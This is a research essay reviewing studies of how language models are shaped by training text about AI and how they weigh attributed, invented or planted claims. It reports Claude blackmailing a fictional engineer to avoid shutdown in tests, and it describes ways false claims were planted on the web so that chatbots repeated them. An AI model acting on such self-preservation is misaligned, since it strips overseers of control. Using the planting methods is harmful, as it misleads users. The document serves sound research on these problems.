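Before Tice and colleagues ran their experiment, the AI Futures Project, which published the dangerous-AI scenario *AI 2027*, had dismissed most of this worry. Its *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that later training affects a model's behaviour much more than text from the web does, and that any single text is "a drop in the ocean". It discusses a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which documents reporting that Claude often cheats on its training tasks made the model cheat more. Further training that addressed the model's behaviour removed most of the effect.

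A single Oldcastle quotation is a negligible share of a model's training data. It is less clear that a whole body of writing that leans one way is negligible too. Tice and colleagues used 5.5 billion synthetic tokens, 5,500 times as many as the 1,000 Oldcastle stories contain. One of their questions came from a passage in *AI 2027*.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* supported the argument about later training. The researchers trained two copies of a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents, or about 340 million tokens, using the good examples for one copy and the bad examples for the other. A third copy skipped this stage. They then trained all three in mathematics, coding and other reasoning, with no safety training.

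On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. The differences mostly disappeared in more realistic tests. In conversations, the copy that had seen good examples and the copy that had seen bad ones usually behaved about equally well, and both did at least as well as the copy that had seen neither. In tests where the model acted as an agent, the three copies' averages did not differ significantly.

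OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped by making alignment more prominent to the model, however the AI systems in them behaved. It also says they may have made the model better at recognising tests. The result doesn't rule out a larger effect from more text or from text added earlier.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, got better results with different documents. Earlier tests at Anthropic, where they work, had found that Claude would sometimes blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. They suspected that when safety training hadn't covered a situation, the model fell back on expectations about AI from its pretraining text, many of which came from science fiction. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude misbehaved more when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

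The researchers wrote synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why, and combined them with stories about admirable AI systems. The best mixture cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In one set of experiments, adding about 12,000 stories (some 30 million tokens) to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many showed an AI handling a difficult conversation well. The benefit of the constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning, in which a model gets rewards for good answers.

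Explaining the reasons for good behaviour seems to have mattered. In a separate experiment with chat transcripts, examples of an assistant resisting temptation reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also discussed its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

Kutasov and colleagues compared their story-trained model with one that hadn't been trained on the documents. A comparison with stories about badly behaved AI would have been more informative, because those stories also helped on some tests in OpenAI's experiment. The Anthropic researchers acknowledge that they don't know which features of the stories are necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic used different documents, models and later training, so their results don't contradict each other. Together, the results suggest that writing about AI can change how a model behaves, but that whether the writing is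 flattering doesn't predict the direction of the change.

### Testing the attribution

None of these experiments tested false attributions. Tice and colleagues varied what the AI systems in the documents did, but both sets of documents were fictional, so comparing them can't show whether it matters that a source is invented. One of the bad examples that OpenAI reproduces is a news feature about "a controlled study" by unnamed researchers.

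An experiment could start with Oldcastle's claim that AI agents hide their mistakes. As in Slocum and colleagues' test of names, researchers would produce three versions of the same documents, with famous experts, invented ones or none. The invented names would have to appear nowhere else in the corpus, so that the researchers could tell whether the model had learned them.

They would then have to test whether the model says that AI agents hide mistakes, and keeps saying so when challenged. They would also have to test whether it hides its own mistakes when it works as an agent, since a model could easily do one without the other. Both tests should come after realistic conversational and safety training, because that training changed the results so much in the existing studies.

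Experiments could also usefully vary the number of documents and the amount of text that contradicts them. A claim that needs 5,000 documents when nobody disputes it might need many more when real researchers report the opposite, and a famous name might make a difference only in that case.

Such a study needn't take very much computing time. Each of Tice and colleagues' full training runs took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip. If computing time is proportional to the number of tokens, adding one billion tokens at the end of an existing run would take about 36 hours. Three versions with five repeats each would take under 600 hours, plus the later training and the tests. The repeats would matter because the difference in effect between a real expert and an invented one could well be smaller than the six-percentage-point gap between Tice and colleagues' baseline and the model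 with bad examples.

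## How models treat attributed claims they read while answering

Changing the names of the people cited made little difference to what a model learned in finetuning. But when a model reads a claim while answering, that one sentence in the context can change the answer, and how often it does depends heavily on who supposedly made the claim.

In most experiments on attributed claims, researchers ask a model a question, record its answer, and then repeat the same prompt with one added sentence, such as "A subject expert chose option C". The words that identify who made the claim are the source label. By changing only the label, for example from an expert to a friend, researchers can see how much it affects the answer. They usually make the claim false, since a model that switches from a correct answer to the suggested wrong one probably did so because of the added sentence.

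### What the word "expert" does

In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) tested four models on 900 yes-or-no questions: 300 about a short passage, 300 that needed several steps of reasoning and 300 moral judgements. They told the models that one, three, five or nine friends, experts or other language models had all given the same answer. That answer was right or wrong at random, so the experts were no more accurate than the friends.

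The models followed wrong answers from groups of nine at these rates:

| Questions | Nine experts | Nine other models |
|---|---|---|
| About a passage | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Several steps of reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgements | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Attributing a claim to nine friends had about the same effect as attributing it to nine other models. The models being tested would have made some of these errors anyway, since they got 10% to 12% of the passage questions wrong without any extra sentence. On the passage questions, attributing the claim to nine other models therefore raised the error rate by only about five percentage points, while attributing it to nine experts raised it by about 25.

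For one model, Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers could also see the probabilities behind each answer. On the passage questions, nine experts who backed the wrong answer multiplied its odds by about 2,900, compared with 40 for nine other models and 10 for nine friends. Even the increase for experts could be justified, since nine independent experts who each had a likelihood ratio of 3 would warrant multiplying the odds by 19,683. Whether the model raised the odds too much depends on whether the nine experts exist and reached their answers separately, and the prompt gave no evidence of either.

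In a second experiment, a human and another language model disagreed. When the human was an expert, the models changed their answers in only 7% to 13% of cases, but 81% to 95% of those changes were towards the expert's answer. When the human was a friend, most changes were towards the other language model's answer.

A single expert can have a much larger effect when nobody disagrees. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) tested four models on 5,000 multiple-choice questions in English and four Indian languages. For questions a model had first answered correctly, they counted how often it switched to a wrong option named in an added sentence. The models switched 41.1% of the time if a subject expert had supposedly chosen that option, and 12.5% of the time if most people had. The expert had the largest effect on every model, with switch rates from 17.0% for GPT-5.4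 to 66.0% for Gemma 4 31B.

These models had to reply with a single letter and couldn't reason first. The researchers also didn't measure how often an irrelevant sentence would have moved a model to the same wrong option. That matters for the smallest percentages, but such switches are unlikely to explain a gap of almost 29 points.

Another possible explanation is sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user seems to want. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested this on two OpenAI models and two Anthropic models from 2026. For each question the models had answered correctly, they had another model pick the most plausible wrong option. They then presented that option as the belief of the user, an unnamed third person, a professor or a textbook, among others.

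Expert and reference sources changed the models' answers far more often than the user's own belief did, though the user had more influence than the unnamed third person. When the user and a professor backed different wrong answers, a model that changed its answer usually switched to the professor's. When the researchers told the models that only a private grader would see the answer, the user's mistaken belief had about the same effect, so trying to please the user can't explain much of that effect.

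Answers from a lookup tool also strongly influenced the models. But when the user only reported that a tool had given the answer, it influenced most models nearly as much. If the same holds for web pages, an article that reports a survey by Tessaly Ridge could influence a model almost as much as the survey itself.

### Invented institutions and repeated claims

Schuster and colleagues showed 13 openly available models two tables that disagreed about a fictional person, building or company. They first recorded the probability that a model gave to each table's answer with no sources shown, then added sources and measured the change. All the sources were invented: newspapers such as the Melvidra News Press, government agencies in fictional places, social media users, and people with common American names.

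All 13 models favoured a table with an invented source over one labelled "No source available". Government agencies had the most influence overall, followed by newspapers, then named people and social media users. The models also favoured newspapers with larger stated circulations and accounts with more followers.

An academic title made only a slight difference, even though the word "expert" had a large effect. A possible reason is that "a subject expert" means someone who knows the subject, while "Dr" in front of an unfamiliar name could refer to a doctorate in any field. Oldcastle has both a doctorate and a relevant job title, and the job title may well matter more.

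The models' preference for government sources was easy to reverse. The researchers took a claim from a social media user, set it against a conflicting claim from a government agency, and strengthened the social media side in one of three ways:

- Showing the same user's table twice moved the models by an average of 30 percentage points.
- Showing the table twice, under the names of two different users, moved them by 34 points.
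- Showing it once, with both users named at the top, moved them by 6 points.

In the first two cases, all 13 models ended up favouring the social media claim. A copy of the claim had about five times the effect of a second user who agreed with it, even though a copy adds no evidence and a second user might add some. If a search returns all five websites that carry the Oldcastle quotation, the repetition could therefore influence a model more than Oldcastle's credentials do.

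The experiment used models from 2024 and 2025 and repeated identical tables, so newer models reading five differently worded articles might behave differently. But the effect didn't depend on a choice between very different sources, since the models also favored the repeated information when neither table had a source.

### Whether models discount weak sources

A model that treats attributed claims as evidence should give less weight to a source that is often wrong. Ravikiran and Vohra tested this by telling models that a source was right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The table shows the share of correct answers that the models then changed to match the source's wrong answer.

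| Model | Source right 20% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Many questions in this benchmark have ten options. If a source is right with probability r and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other nine, its choice has a likelihood ratio of 9r / (1 − r). That is 2.25 for a source that is right 20% of the time and 81 for one that is right 90% of the time. Gemma's pattern is at least in the right direction. Qwen's answers seem to have been unaffected by the source's accuracy figure. GPT-5.4 mostly kept its answers, even though it got only 46% of the questions right by itself and could have improved a lot by following a source that is right 90% of the time.

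All four models followed "a subject expert", a title anyone can make up, more often than a source described as right 90% of the time. Claude followed the expert 37.0% of the time and the other source 20.3% of the time. Each label appeared in only one wording, so other wordings might give a different result.

Very small models can adopt an answer attributed to almost anyone. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) told three models with two to three billion weights that a professor, a friend or the user's dog thought a particular answer was right. The models could reason before answering, and SmolLM3 once reasoned that "the user is probably not an expert, but their dog is". The researchers sampled 200 to 500 answers to each prompt and found that, for Qwen and Gemma, the dog's opinion multiplied the odds of the suggested answer by at least seven on average.

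The researchers then included a stated accuracy, r, for the source. With four options, a suggestion should multiply the odds of the suggested answer by 3r / (1 − r). This factor is 1 at 25%, the accuracy of a random guess, and below that a suggestion should make the answer less likely. Qwen and Gemma moved towards the suggested answer even when the stated accuracy was 0%. Raising it from 5% to 95% should have made the effect on the odds 361 times as large, but the effect grew only about 4.3 times as large for Qwen and 1.5 times for Gemma.

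Both models moved away from an answer when the prompt said that a professor thought it was wrong, so they could handle a direct statement that an answer was wrong. But they had trouble inferring that a suggestion from a source who is never right is evidence against that answer. Even attributing a suggestion to "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" made the suggested answer slightly more likely. The researchers suspect that training which rewards models for following hints may be partly responsible. In a tiny artificial model, they found that such rewards made the model respond strongly to a source that carried no information.

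Jhang found that anonymous hearsay had a weaker effect on models. In at least seven of the 15 set-ups, the words "someone said" also made models more likely to move in the wrong direction, for example by becoming less confident after a sentence that should have made them more confident.

Tests that name real publishers more closely resemble a chatbot searching the web. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) used 132 news sites that outside raters had scored for reliability. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as the ratio of teachers to pupils in a given country and year. They then told each model that one of the sites had reported a figure, either the correct one or one off by a factor of two or three, and asked it to answer again.

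The researchers compared cases in which a more reliable and a less reliable site gave the same figure for the same question. The models shifted their answers more for the more reliable site only about half the time, as they would by chance. A site's popularity influenced them about twice as much as its reliability, though both effects were weak. Newer and larger models were better at accepting figures that improved their answers, but no better at telling reliable sites from unreliable ones.

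This result is less damning than it sounds, because the reliability scores describe a site's news coverage, and a poor news site can copy a World Bank statistic as accurately as a good one. A sensible reader might not distinguish much between them on such a question. The lack of improvement in newer models is harder to excuse, since models can often rate well-known outlets sensibly when asked.

Models can use a source's record if they see it in detail. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, gave six models a log of 20 river forecasts by each of two fictional villagers. One villager had been right 18 times and the other 10. The models gave a new forecast 15.5 to 41.1 percentage points more probability if the better forecaster endorsed it than if the other did. A reader who started at 50% and took the records at face value would end at 90% for the better forecaster and 50% for the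 other, a difference of 40 points. The models with the largest gaps therefore used the log about as much as they should have.

Guan also found that the effect of a title depended on the subject. Most of the models gave an obscure New Age statement more credit if it came from a spiritual leader than from a scientist, but favored the scientist when the statement used the language of physics. Someone who invents an expert to support a figure about factory software would naturally choose a title that fits, such as chief analyst.

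### When the instructions say to ignore the source

Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, explicitly told models to discard untrustworthy sources. They wrote documents about fictional government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of publications ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to a fan fiction site. They labelled each document with a web address and mixed in irrelevant pages.

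The researchers set three tasks. In the first, only a dubious document answered the question, and the model was supposed to say that it didn't know. In the second, a reliable document gave a slightly different answer from the dubious one. In the third, the model had to write a summary from a reliable document and a dubious one. The table gives the failure rates for fan fiction, with Britannica as the reliable source in the last two tasks.

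| Model | Fan fiction is the only source | Two conflicting answers | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 24.3% | 29.5% |
| o4-mini | 96.7% | 2.3% | 33.5% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 2.8% | 48.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

The low rates in the middle column suggest that most of these models could distinguish the better document from the worse one. They still nearly always used the worse one when it was the only one they had. The Oldcastle article is likely to be a model's only source, because few other pages will contain a figure for AI agents in mid-sized factories.

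The summaries show that a model can use a dubious claim even after noticing the problem. In one case, Gemini reasoned that fan fiction was creative writing and that it should use the story only if another document supported it. It then wrote that the fictional agency might run a "Climate Resilience Grant Program", which appeared only in the story.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are much better at following long instructions. The three that reason before answering (o4-mini, o3 and Gemini) also made far fewer errors than GPT-4o when the documents conflicted, which suggests that better reasoning helps.

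Schuster and colleagues asked models directly which of two sources was more credible and compared the replies with the sources the models had followed when answering questions. In 38 of 195 comparisons, a model clearly favoured one kind of source when asked and the other when answering. Asking a chatbot whether it trusts a kind of source is therefore not a reliable way to predict how it will use one.

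### When following an expert is reasonable

These experiments can make models look more gullible than they are, because the researchers knew that the expert was wrong and the model lacked that information. Shapira and colleagues argue for judging a change of answer by the support the model had for it at the time, not by whether the new answer was correct. A person who changes an exam answer after hearing that a professor chose a different one is usually being sensible.

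With an irrelevant extra sentence, the models in Ravikiran and Vohra's study got 49.9% of the questions right. Accuracy fell by 19.9 points, to 30.0%, if an expert backed a wrong option, and rose by 35.0 points, to 84.9%, if an expert backed the right one. By a rough calculation, deferring this much would improve accuracy overall if experts were right more than 19.9 / (19.9 + 35.0) = 36% of the time. Real subject experts should easily exceed that in their own field.

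A model that never defers to attributed claims will also reject correct ones. Shapira and colleagues ran a version of their test in which half the questions were ones the model had first answered incorrectly, and the added claim was correct. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% of the answers that users suggested and 98% of those from credible sources. Claude Opus 5 adopted only 21% and 27%. Opus 5 would be harder to mislead with an invented analyst, but it would also reject many correct answers from a textbook.

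### Whether the expert exists

This defence applies only to experts who exist and gave the answer. As the earlier example showed, an analyst's word is much weaker evidence if half of the analysts cited this way are invented. A model that treats every job title as genuine fails to account for this, even if it weighs real experts perfectly.

Most of the experiments can't detect this mistake. "A subject expert" has no name to look up, so the model can only decide how much weight the phrase deserves. Schuster and colleagues did use names, but the companies and places in their questions were invented too, so a search would have found nothing about either side. Guan's villagers lived in an openly fictional village. None of these researchers compared a real expert with an invented one who had the same credentials and made the same claim.

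These studies also gave the models no way to look up a source. Many of the prompts allowed only a letter or a single word in reply, and Shapira and colleagues' lookup tool could only return an answer to the question. So the results don't show how often a model with web search would check, unprompted, whether Maren Oldcastle works at Tessaly Ridge. Public chatbots can search, so they are a better place to look for this.

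To test whether a model checks a quoted source, researchers could give it the same article with either a real analyst or an invented one and record its searches. The model would have to search for Oldcastle or the firm, and give the figure less weight if it found nothing. A search for "AI agents in manufacturing" would not count as a check, because it might only find more copies of the quotation. The results on dubious documents suggest testing the search and the weighting separately, since a model may notice a problem and still use the claim.

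A model that doesn't check a claim can still help the user by saying where it came from. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* describes a test that put a false fact in a labelled part of the prompt. When the unmodified Qwen3 8B went along with the fact, it almost always said it came from the prompt. On simple questions, only 9% of its answers used the fact without mentioning the source. If chatbots treat web pages similarly, a user would at least see Oldcastle's name beside the figure and could look her up. But a user who doesn't look her up may find the figure more convincing because it comes with a chief analyst's name.

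### Remedies and how much they help

The simplest remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt. Schuster and colleagues told models to assess the credibility of the sources and not to let repetition sway them. This weakened the effect of repetition, but in most cases it didn't restore the original preference for the government source. Guo and colleagues put their hints in a mock web page and added an explicit warning not to trust it. The warning cut the hints' effect on the odds of the suggested answer by a factor of roughly three to seven, though the models still moved towards that answer.

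Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, asked three models to write short reports from web pages that disagreed. They measured the share of a report's claims that one page supported and another contradicted. A lower share is better, because a claim that acknowledges both sides counts as agreeing with both. Asking GPT-5.4 Mini to hedge and consider every perspective lowered its share only from 51.3% to 50.4%. More detailed rules lowered it to 50.2%, but slightly raised Qwen3 32B's share. The scoring may explain some of this, because it can penalise a report for stating each side in a separate sentence.

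The researchers had more success when they showed a model the specific conflicts and asked it to answer again. They tried this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, with ten pages from a Google search for each question.

| Model | Search results only | With general advice about evidence | After seeing the conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 84.9% | 86.8% | 89.0% |
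| GPT-4.1 Mini | 84.2% | 84.5% | 85.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82.6% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 80.9% | 82.3% | 83.2% |

For three of the four models, general advice alone produced about half to two-thirds of the gain. GPT-4.1 Mini's total gain was only about one percentage point. When gpt-oss-20b also rated the trustworthiness of each page first, its accuracy rose from 85.03% to 85.19%, or about one more correct answer in 600. Showing conflicts can also do harm. One model had correctly answered that chewing gum is legal in Singapore, where only importing and selling it are banned. It changed its answer after concluding that several authoritative pages contradicted it.

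Ashkinaze and colleagues also found that simple instructions helped, including one that told the model to rate a site's reliability before reconsidering its answer. That instruction is promising for well-known sites, since the model may have learned about them in training, but it offers much less protection against a new consultancy with an impressive description.

Shapira and colleagues found that prompts warning models against agreeing with the user reduced deference to the user, but also made the models less willing to accept answers from reliable sources. The two effects were closely correlated. In two small models, the researchers also set to zero 1,000 weights chosen for their role in sycophancy. These models then agreed with mistaken users less often, but they also accepted fewer correct answers from experts and textbooks.

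Finetuning gave the largest improvement, though only in one small model, Gemma 3 4B. Schuster and colleagues trained it to give the same probabilities whether or not a claim appeared twice, and also told it to consider credibility. When a government agency's claim conflicted with a repeated, unsourced claim, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 percentage points to 9.6. The model kept about 73% of its original preference for the agency, and the training also worked for kinds of sources it hadn't included.

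That training would help with five copies of the Oldcastle quotation, but it wouldn't make the model doubt Oldcastle herself, because it deliberately preserves trust in impressive labels and used only invented agencies and newspapers. Prompting a model to judge credibility has a similar weakness if the model can't search, since it knows only what the article says about Tessaly Ridge.

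## Tests with planted sources on public chatbots

In the experiments on source labels, researchers put the false claim directly into the prompt. A false claim on a web page must first enter a chatbot's weights or search results before the chatbot can repeat it to users. A few people have tested whether this happens by publishing something false and then asking public chatbots about it.

### A made-up eye disease

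In early 2024 a Swedish team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a condition called bixonimania. Its supposed symptoms were sore eyes and dark eyelids, caused by blue light from screens.

In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, the researcher explains that she wanted to show her students how information gets into language models. She knew that developers train on Common Crawl, and she expected a university researcher to count for more than a company. So she invented a researcher named Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, which roughly means "lying loser", and gave him a post at Asteria Horizon University in Nova City, California, a university and city that don't exist.

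The team published two blog posts, the first in mid-March 2024, and then two preprints (papers that have not been peer reviewed) on 26 April and 6 May. A careful reader would have seen that the preprints were a joke. One contained the words "this entire paper is made up", and the acknowledgements thanked a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of her laboratory on the USS Enterprise.

Nature revealed the experiment on 7 April 2026. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* summarises Nature's findings. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini said it was caused by too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some questions named the disease, and others asked only about eyelid discolouration from blue light.

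A patient who described only the symptoms was less likely to hear of bixonimania. When Osmanovic Thunström reported red eyelids, the chatbot suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It mentioned bixonimania only after she ruled those out and said she spent a lot of time in front of a screen.

The disease also appeared in the medical journal Cureus. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, November 2024) reported on 250 real patients with dark circles under their eyes. It described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the problem and cited one of the preprints. The journal retracted the article on 30 March 2026, after Nature asked about it. By April the preprint server had removed both preprints.

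Osmanovic Thunström thinks the journal citation made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real. That is plausible, but she gives no comparison of their answers from before and after the article came out.

### Where the answers came from

Kumar (2026), in *AI medical misinformation fooled every major chatbot*, dates the Copilot answer to 13 April 2024. That was four weeks after the first blog post and 13 days before the first preprint, so Copilot can't have relied on the preprints. The blog post was also very unlikely to be in the model's weights, since Microsoft would have needed a model trained and released within those four weeks. Copilot uses Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and probably found the blog post that way.

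Copilot may instead have found nothing and accepted the question's premise. Its description, "intriguing and relatively rare", would suit almost any unfamiliar disease. In 2025, researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, put made-up diseases, symptoms and tests into fictional patient notes, and chatbots often explained them confidently, according to a summary on Lenz, an automated claim checker. Gemini's answer is better evidence that a chatbot had used the planted text, because nobody could guess blue light from the disease's name. But the question may have already mentioned blue light, which would weaken that evidence.

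So the best-known answers from 2024 provide little evidence about training data, although the experiment was meant to show how it works. Reports on the experiment often don't distinguish between the two routes. OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a register of incidents, blames the chatbots' "training data and response generation processes" without separating them.

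The experiment also can't show whether the invented university made chatbots more likely to accept the disease. The team didn't publish a version without the university, and Copilot accepted the disease before the preprints gave it any academic backing.

A test by the BBC journalist Thomas Germain in February 2026 is easier to interpret. He spent 20 minutes writing a page called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" for his own website, and ranked himself first, citing a made-up championship in South Dakota. He also listed real reporters who had given permission and reporters he had invented. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he says that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the page within 24 hours.

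The chatbots retrieved the claim from the web rather than learning it in training. In a forum discussion of the test, *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI and it only took twenty minutes*, one commenter noted that Google listed January 2025 as the training cut-off for Gemini 3, more than a year before Germain wrote the page. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), Anthropic's Claude didn't repeat the claim. Claude may have retrieved the page and discounted it, or it may never have retrieved the page, which would be a very different kind of success.

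### Telling weights from retrieval

Dates can show that a chatbot didn't learn a planted claim in training, as in Germain's case, but they can't rule out that it found the claim through search. By 2026 a new model could have trained on the blog posts, the preprints and the Cureus article, and it could also have found any surviving copies through search.

The most direct check is to ask the same question with search switched off. Testers can do this through a company's API, which lets them choose the model's tools. Telling a consumer chatbot not to search is less reliable, because the user can't see everything the system adds to the context.

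Even with search off, the tester has to work out whether the model learned about bixonimania in training or is guessing. Suppose 30 of 100 answers about the cause of bixonimania mention screens or blue light. The tester should then ask the same question about another invented eye disease, with an equally odd name that has never appeared online. If about 30 of those 100 answers also mention screens or blue light, the model is guessing. If only two do, it almost certainly learned about bixonimania in training.

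A link under a chatbot's answer shows that the system found a page, but not that the answer depended on it. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, who audited chatbots for Russian propaganda, note that chatbots often cite sources that contradict their own answers.

Open models allow a fuller check. The web pages in Ai2's Dolma 3 corpus run up to December 2024, late enough to include all the bixonimania texts. Because the team made up the word, a tester could quickly search the corpus for it to see whether any of the texts got in, then question the Olmo 3 models with web search turned off. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

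### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish large numbers of pro-Russian claims. Some researchers suspect it is meant to influence chatbots, a tactic they call LLM grooming. Unlike Osmanovic Thunström and Germain, its operators aren't running an experiment, so outsiders have had to test its effect on chatbots.

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published an audit of ten chatbots. NewsGuard asked them about 15 false claims that the network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025. The chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time, according to the text of the report in the AI Incident Database.

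*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller test of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, run in April 2025. Of the 13 prompts, five came from NewsGuard, three concerned broad claims that major media had already debunked, and five closely followed obscure Pravda stories on topics such as biological laboratories in Armenia. The researchers entered each prompt four times per chatbot in Manchester and four times in Bern, which produced 416 answers.

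Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, 14 of them from Gemini. Another 34 answers (8%) cited a Pravda site, nearly all of them from Copilot. Only four of the 34 used the site to support a false claim. Most of the others warned that the claim was unverified or linked it to disinformation, but about a third presented the Pravda site as one side of "conflicting reports", which makes it look more respectable than it is.

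The gap between 33% and 5% has several possible causes. The two tests used different chatbots and mostly different prompts. Alyukov and colleagues say NewsGuard chose obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, didn't publish all of them, and counted some answers toward its 33% even though they flagged the claim as disinformation. The 5% figure depends just as much on the choice of 13 prompts.

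In NewsGuard's *March 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), 11 chatbots repeated false claims from the news in general 30.9% of the time. If that figure is roughly comparable to the one for Pravda's claims, chatbots repeated Pravda's claims about as often as other false claims, and the huge number of pages behind them may have had little effect.

### Topics with little competing text

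All 34 citations of Pravda sites came in answers to NewsGuard's prompts or to the five prompts based on obscure stories. The 96 answers to the three broad prompts contained none. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence of grooming and that the chatbots cited Pravda because of data voids, which are topics that reliable sources barely cover.

The evidence for data voids is fairly good, though the study used only three broad prompts. The evidence against grooming is weaker. Alyukov and colleagues expected successful grooming to produce Pravda citations for all kinds of prompts. But someone who floods the web with a false claim should also do best where nobody else has written about the subject, so both explanations predict much the same pattern. They also accept that people can create data voids deliberately. Because they used ordinary chatbots connected to search engines,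 they couldn't test what the models had learned in training.

Lawfare describes how fringe sites can make a false story dominate a neglected topic by repeating the same specific terms until a search for those terms finds little else. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network in Wikipedia articles and in the notes that X users add to misleading posts. A reader or chatbot could then find a Pravda claim on a site with a much better reputation.

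Germain's page had no competing sources. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's search data for hot-dog-eating tech journalists was a flat line. Nobody else had used the word "bixonimania" either. The Oldcastle figure would have a similar advantage. Such tests therefore show how chatbots handle subjects with almost no other sources. Chatbots would probably repeat a lie about a well-covered subject much less often.

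### Why a retraction may not reach the answer

A retraction can't alter the weights of a model that is already trained. The bixonimania case illustrates why a retraction can also fail with a chatbot that searches the web.

Cureus published its retraction as a separate document with its own identifier, so a chatbot can retrieve the original article without the notice. At least one plain-text copy of the article starts with the title, date and authors but no warning. A search for bixonimania might also miss the notice, because the reason Tangermann quotes from it in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* doesn't name the disease: "three irrelevant references, including one reference to a fictitious disease".

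The removed preprints contained the plainest statement that the disease was made up, whereas the Cureus article presented the disease as real. A chatbot that found only the article would therefore have had less reason for doubt than one that read a preprint to the end. The Internet Archive, which keeps copies of old web pages, still has the first preprint.

News coverage probably did more than the retraction to correct the chatbots. Kumar reports that many chatbots started to call the disease fictional right after Nature's article, and says that companies "immediately updated their database". Much more likely, the chatbots found the article through search, since several companies are unlikely to have retrained their models within days. If so, the same models might still describe bixonimania as real with search switched off.

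Most retracted papers get no such coverage. The wording of the question also matters, because someone who asks about a paper by name may well get the news of its withdrawal, while a general question may bring up an old article that praised it.

### Whether newer models do better

There are some signs of improvement. In March 2026, before Nature had published anything, ChatGPT's answer to the magazine described bixonimania as "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label". Tangermann reports that an answer a few days later described the disease as real. OpenAI responded that its models had become better at giving safe and accurate medical information.

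Two answers aren't enough to show whether they had. A chatbot generates its words partly at random, and its search results change from day to day. When Alyukov and colleagues repeated the same prompts, Gemini's answers differed on whether they supported the false claim in 17% of comparisons on average. For the other three chatbots, the figure was 3% to 4%. A single screenshot of a right or wrong answer is therefore weak evidence of what a chatbot usually does.

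NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) found that chatbots failed to counter the Pravda network's claims 24% of the time. This figure includes cases where a chatbot declined to answer, whereas the earlier 33% counted only repeated claims. If the questions were equally hard, repetition therefore fell by at least nine percentage points.

In November 2025 a writer for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) tried two of NewsGuard's prompts on ChatGPT and Copilot. Both chatbots rejected the claims and linked to fact-checkers. But one of the prompts, about whether Ukraine's president had banned the social network Truth Social, may never have been a hard test, because it hadn't produced any Pravda citations in April either (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025, table in *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*).

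The Odessa Journal, a Ukrainian news site, reports that the overall rate of false claims in NewsGuard's chatbot tests rose from 18% in 2024 to 35% in 2025. Part of this rise could come from chatbots declining fewer questions, which gives them more chances to be wrong.

Companies have since replaced all the models in these audits with much more capable ones. The newer models should be better at noticing a joke about the USS Enterprise, but the added capability may help less with a serious-sounding planted page on a subject that no other page covers.

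### Testing false claims about AI

None of the claims planted in these tests was about AI. There also seems to be no published test of whether chatbots still repeat KPMG's disputed case studies or the results of Aidan Toner-Rodgers's disowned paper on AI in a materials laboratory.

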